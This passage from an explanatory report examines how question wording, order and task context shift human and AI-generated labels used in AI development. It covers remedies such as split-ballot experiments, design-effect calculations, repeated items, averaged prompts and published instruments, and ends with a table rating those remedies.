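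Many raters are also supposed to apply a policy whether or not they agree with it, so weighting their answers by age or country makes little sense. But the company's policy team can label a sample of replies itself and see which question wording brings raters closest to its own decisions. Opinion researchers can't make this check because they have no reference answers to compare with.

### Interviews and trial runs

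In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a draft question and explain how they understood it. Ten interviews about the sore knee would probably reveal both meanings of "medical advice", while 10,000 labels would show only that raters disagree. The company could then put a definition in the question. Eckman and colleagues also recommend wording that an eighth-grader (aged about 13 or 14) could read. Interviews are cheap, but they don't show how many labels a confusing term affects.

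The interviewer's wording matters too. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) analyses 67 interviews about a draft health questionnaire. One question asked how important it was that people be judged by their own actions and not by their relatives'. In 41 interviews, the follow-up questions suggested a deliberately unlikely interpretation, such as "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other 26, the follow-up questions were open-ended, such as "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

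People who were offered the unlikely interpretation accepted it more than five times as often as people who were asked open questions volunteered it. The open questions brought out more than four times as many other interpretations. Some of those who accepted the suggestion may have been sincere, since it is easier to recognise a thought than to recall one. Still, an interviewer who asks raters "Did you count home remedies?" could easily find a problem that doesn't exist, so it is safer to ask "What did you count as medical advice?"

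Some labelling projects hold similar conversations. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of Arabic, French and Swahili online posts labelled for abuse against women, the researchers met their raters after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. The meetings exposed faults in the guidelines, so the researchers revised them and had the earlier posts labelled again. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes asking raters to explain their thinking about particular labels, and considering any label that draws negative feedback for removal or major revision.

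Meetings like these find faults in the instructions, but measuring the improvement would require a second group that kept the old guidelines. Discussion can also raise agreement by leading everyone to the same misreading.

Many teams still choose wordings by their own judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked the questions for their delivery-van experiment by a ranked vote among themselves. The winning question about "better decision-making" barely changed people's choices. A small pilot might have revealed this before the main experiment.

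A language model can also check a draft question for obvious faults. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) recommends this only as a supplement to established methods. The study tested a single round of checking and warns that a model's political leanings could affect its advice.

### A split ballot inside a labelling project

The company can measure how much a wording changes the labels by randomly assigning each rater to one of two versions. Kern and colleagues used random assignment to compare five layouts in a project of realistic size. Each layout had about 180 raters, who labelled up to 50 tweets each and produced about 9,000 labels in total.

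Suppose half the raters see "Does this reply give medical advice?" and the other half see "Does this reply tell the user how to deal with a health problem?" Both groups receive the same policy and replies, and each rater sees the same wording throughout.

The company wants to be able to detect a gap between 50% and 55% answering yes. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of independent answers needed for each version is

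n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. If the shares are 0.50 and 0.55, n is about 1,560.

Labels from one rater aren't independent, because a rater who defines medical advice broadly will say yes to many replies. Survey researchers allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the number of answers needed:

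Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater and ρ (rho) is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The company therefore needs about 5,400 labels from 108 raters for each version. It could get them by having 1,800 replies labelled three times under each wording.

Asking the same raters for more labels helps less and less.

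| Labels per rater | Design effect | Raters per version | Labels per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 227 | 2,270 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 86 | 17,200 |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 80 | 80,000 |

The company needs at least 78 raters per version (1,560 × 0.05), however many labels each rater supplies. This is a serious obstacle for projects that rely on a few experts. With 15 experts per version, a project could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, even with unlimited labels.

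The result depends heavily on the correlation, which the company should estimate from a trial run. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, by separating the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the occasion. They applied the method to 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Their estimates imply a within-rater correlation of about 0.02 if an error is a label that departs from the group's consensus, and about 0.30 if it is a label that the rater personally rejected two months later.

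Both figures are imprecise because there were only four raters, and both concern errors rather than labels. But with 50 labels per rater, a correlation of 0.02 would require 62 raters per version, and a correlation of 0.30 would require 490.

By the same arithmetic, if the correlation was 0.05, Kern and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect differences between two layouts as small as about 4 points. That is enough for their larger effects but casts doubt on one of the smaller ones, a 1.4-point difference in hate-speech labels between the two orders of a two-screen layout. They report a test statistic of 5.93 for this difference, but treating every label as independent gives only about 2.1, and accounting for clustering should normally lower that.

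Such an experiment adds only a modest cost if the company needs the labels anyway. The company should set its rules for excluding careless raters beforehand, so that it doesn't drop different kinds of people from the two groups. It should also compare the labels reply by reply, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total and still alter what a model learns.

If the gap between the two versions is real, comparing the results of each with the policy team's own labels can show which to keep. Questions about raters' opinions may have no correct answers to compare against, and then the honest course is to report both results.

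### Repeated items and test items

Part of any difference in labels between two wordings may be random error, which repeated items can measure. A rater labels some replies twice, some time apart, without being told that they are repeats. Long labelling tasks suit this method better than surveys do, because one repeat is easy to hide among hundreds of similar items. Repeating one reply in 20 adds 5% to the cost.

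Suppose 10% of labels change when raters see the same question again, and 16% change when they see it reworded. The rewording then accounts for only about 6 of those 16 percentage points.

Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same answers twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported such a check. One of their interviewees, asked about people checking their own earlier labels, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

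A recent exception is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and raters nearly always gave these the top score.

Stable answers can still be wrong, as when a rater consistently leaves out home remedies. A rater can also pass an attention check by recognising two identical responses and still misread the main question. Test items with known answers can reveal such misreadings, but they suit only tasks that have a right answer. In an opinion task, they would penalise raters for disagreeing with the developer.

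Eckman and colleagues also suggested timing raters and warning those who rush. In surveys, such warnings slowed people down without making them quit early. None of the labelling studies described here tested these warnings. Raters may get faster with practice, so a minimum time borrowed from surveys could flag skilled raters as rushing.

### When it helps to combine wordings

If no single wording is clearly best, the company could use several and average the answers. Let T be the share of raters who would say yes to a perfect question, and b the bias of each actual wording. The average over k wordings is

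T + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k) / k

If the biases are typically about 6 points, independent of each other, and as likely to be positive as negative, averaging four wordings reduces the typical error to about 3 points. If all four have the same bias of 6 points, averaging changes nothing. Four paraphrases that all contain the words "medical advice" would share that term's ambiguity. (Paired negations are useful because their biases should point in opposite directions.)

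Averaging also fails if the wordings measure different things, because there is then no single T. Suppose 50% of raters say a reply gives "medical advice" and 80% say it gives "health information". The average, 65%, measures neither. Chew and colleagues point out that psychologists check whether questions reflect the same underlying quality before combining them, and that a single score is not meaningful if the questions reflect different qualities. A company can first check whether the replies that get the most yes answers under one wording also get the most under the other. It should then read the replies whose labels changed.

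Combining question formats also requires caution. A developer could ask raters to compare two replies and also ask an item-specific question about how harmful each one is. Averaging the two results would mix a preference with a safety judgment. It makes more sense to use the harm ratings to exclude dangerous replies and the comparisons to rank the rest.

The most direct test of combining wordings used AI raters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five language models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each of several judging tasks. They checked how closely the resulting scores correlated with human scores for three datasets.

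| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five wordings | Only items where most wordings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Subasic and colleagues emphasise the last column, but it leaves out the items on which the wordings conflicted. On tasks with more than two possible scores, these made up 41% of the total and were probably the hardest. The middle column is a fairer test and shows a useful gain. Some of that gain may come from judging each item five times, or from an average being finer than a single whole-number score. The researchers didn't compare their method with using one prompt five times.

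Five wordings also cost five times as much as one. Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict which items needed the extra wordings. This cut the cost to about twice that of a single prompt and recovered 86% of the decisions.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also easily shift its meaning. One prompt uses "understandable" to describe a response, and another uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the disagreement between wordings may be a reasonable response to different questions.

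### Publishing the instrument

Publishing the full instrument lets other people find a wording effect, repeat the work with another version, and judge whether the wording was meant to steer answers, though it doesn't correct any answers. Eckman and colleagues recommend releasing the instructions, examples, test questions and exact prompts, along with information about the raters.

Eckman and colleagues follow the example of American polling, where firms that join a transparency programme agree to disclose such details. Member firms' polls have been more accurate than those of other firms, though the researchers recognise that this may only mean that firms with good methods are more willing to publish them.

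Some choices that don't look like wording also have large effects. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, so the team labelled whole exchanges instead of sentences, expecting this to improve agreement. A claim repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, even though repetition may influence a jury. Harvey and colleagues found that teams often treat such decisions as defaults and never document them.

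A developer collecting preference data could also store a version number with every answer to record which questions and instructions the rater saw. Without one, answers to different questions look the same once they are combined. Adding the number would take almost no effort, and the developer could later check whether a change in raters' preferences began when the instructions changed.

### Replacing people with AI raters

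AI raters don't get tired and can judge every reply under the same instructions, so they can seem to avoid these problems. They often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, and all but the oldest model agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44.

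*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a formal test for developers to run before switching to an AI rater. The test compares agreement in a panel that includes the AI rater with agreement among people alone. The researchers tried it on 300 items with known answers, using 45 combinations of model and prompting method. All 36 combinations that were less accurate than the average person failed, and eight of the other nine passed. The test doesn't work when people hardly agree with one another, because an AI rater whose answers carry no information can then pass.

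An AI rater that passes such a test with one prompt may not pass it with another. In a September 2026 study, Reiter and colleagues measured the resulting uncertainty by having seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The variance of the share of tweets labelled offensive was 76.7 times what it would have been if the sampling of tweets were the only source of uncertainty. For hate speech, it was 110.6 times as large. With a model and design picked from this set, 3,000 tweets therefore gave an estimate about as precise as 39 tweets would with sampling error alone, or 27 for hate speech.

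The corresponding figures for Kern and colleagues' five human layouts were 13 to 15. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the AI figures include the choice of model while the human figures don't include the choice of workforce. Without the choice of model, the AI figures are 57.7 and 45.5, still at least three times the human ones.

Reiter and colleagues recommend testing at least two reasonable designs on the same items, with every model under consideration, and reporting the range of results. Testing the designs on people can't replace this, because the same layout change shifted the responses of people and models in opposite directions. Using one design throughout can keep comparisons between groups or dates valid, but only if the design affects all of them equally.

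Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of their instructions constant, so their figures don't measure the effect of paraphrasing, which Subasic and colleagues tested. When a model judged the same items repeatedly with an identical prompt, agreement was 0.89. Across five wordings, it fell to an average of 0.40 in one analysis and 0.24 in another. For ten paid raters who worked from the same five wordings, agreement was 0.80. This figure may overstate the raters' consistency, because they could remember their earlier ratings. The researchers only made sure that nobody judged the same item under two wordings in a row.

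Paraphrasing mattered least when the prompt set a concrete standard, such as whether an answer followed from the evidence provided. But it could still change which model ranked first. In a test of factual answers, GPT-4o ranked from first to third out of four models depending on the wording, while in one test of conversation the ranking never changed.

The order of questions can also matter. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% when it followed one about Al Gore. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 18 pairs of questions in both orders. The audit, published in July, used a regularity that holds closely in human surveys:

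P(the two answers differ, A asked first) = P(the two answers differ, B asked first)

In the Gallup poll, these probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225, even though the order of the questions changed opinions of both men. The model's answers broke the rule in 13 of the 18 pairs. In one pair, changing the order shifted its probability of answering yes to a question by 99 percentage points.

Kang doesn't conclude that models process questions differently from people. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave most answers a probability above 99% or below 1%, so its probabilities didn't resemble the spread of opinion in a population. Swapping the neutral labels on the answer options, A and B, also changed the verdict on the rule in four of the 13 pairs where Kang tried it. When a question changes, an AI rater like this might switch from almost certain approval to almost certain rejection rather than move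 from 54% to 46%. The audit covered a single small model, so it shows what developers should check but not how common the problem is.

Earlier research mostly looked for human response biases in models. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models and found that they generally didn't react to changes in a question the way people do, especially after training on human feedback. In a later study that Kang describes, Rupprecht and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews and found that nearly all favoured the last option. People who read a list tend to favour the early options, so a correction designed for human readers could make an AI rater's bias worse.

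Seemingly harmless changes to the task around a question can matter more than paraphrasing the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". The models answered either with no context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An AI rater might therefore express different preferences when told to act as a teacher marking an essay than when shown a customer complaint, though the study didn't test ratings of chatbot replies.

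The newest AI raters in these experiments were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later models may be more consistent. AI judgments also cost little, so a developer can run every item under a dozen prompts, which makes wording effects easier to find. But even a consistent AI rater can't provide evidence of what people think. Harvey and colleagues treat using AI-generated answers to a question about human preferences as a fault in itself, however closely those answers match people's own.

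The table counts a remedy as tested if researchers have tried it on labels or ratings of the kind used in AI development and measured the result.

| Status | Remedy | What it does about wording effects | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Random assignment of versions | Measures the effect on labels and on trained models | Needs many raters, not just many labels |
| Tested | Repeated items | Separate random error from the effect of wording | About 5% more labels; miss consistent mistakes |
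| Tested | Rater training | Moves raters towards a chosen standard | Unsuitable when the developer wants raters' own views |
| Tested on AI raters only | Averaging equivalent wordings | Reduces biases that differ between wordings | Up to five times the cost; leaves shared biases |
| Plausible | Cognitive interviews and trial runs | Find terms that people misunderstand | A few days; leading questions create false problems |
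| Plausible | Item-specific questions and paired negations | Avoid or offset automatic agreement | New questions to write; negations cause misreading |
| Plausible | Timing raters and warning those who rush | May reduce careless answers | Could penalise practised raters |
| Plausible | Publishing the instrument and storing its version | Lets others find the effect | Little money; corrects nothing by itself |
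| Unsuitable | More answers to the same question | Nothing | Makes a biased result look more certain |
| Unsuitable | Weighting raters to match the population | Nothing, since it corrects who answers and not what they were asked | Wrong for tasks that apply a policy |
| Unsuitable | Averaging questions with different meanings | Hides the difference | Produces a score that measures neither |
| Unsuitable | Filtering out raters whose scores vary within a theme | Can remove careful raters | May make the majority stricter |
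| Unsuitable | An AI rater with a single untested prompt | Replaces human wording effects with the model's own | Cheap, but the error stays hidden |
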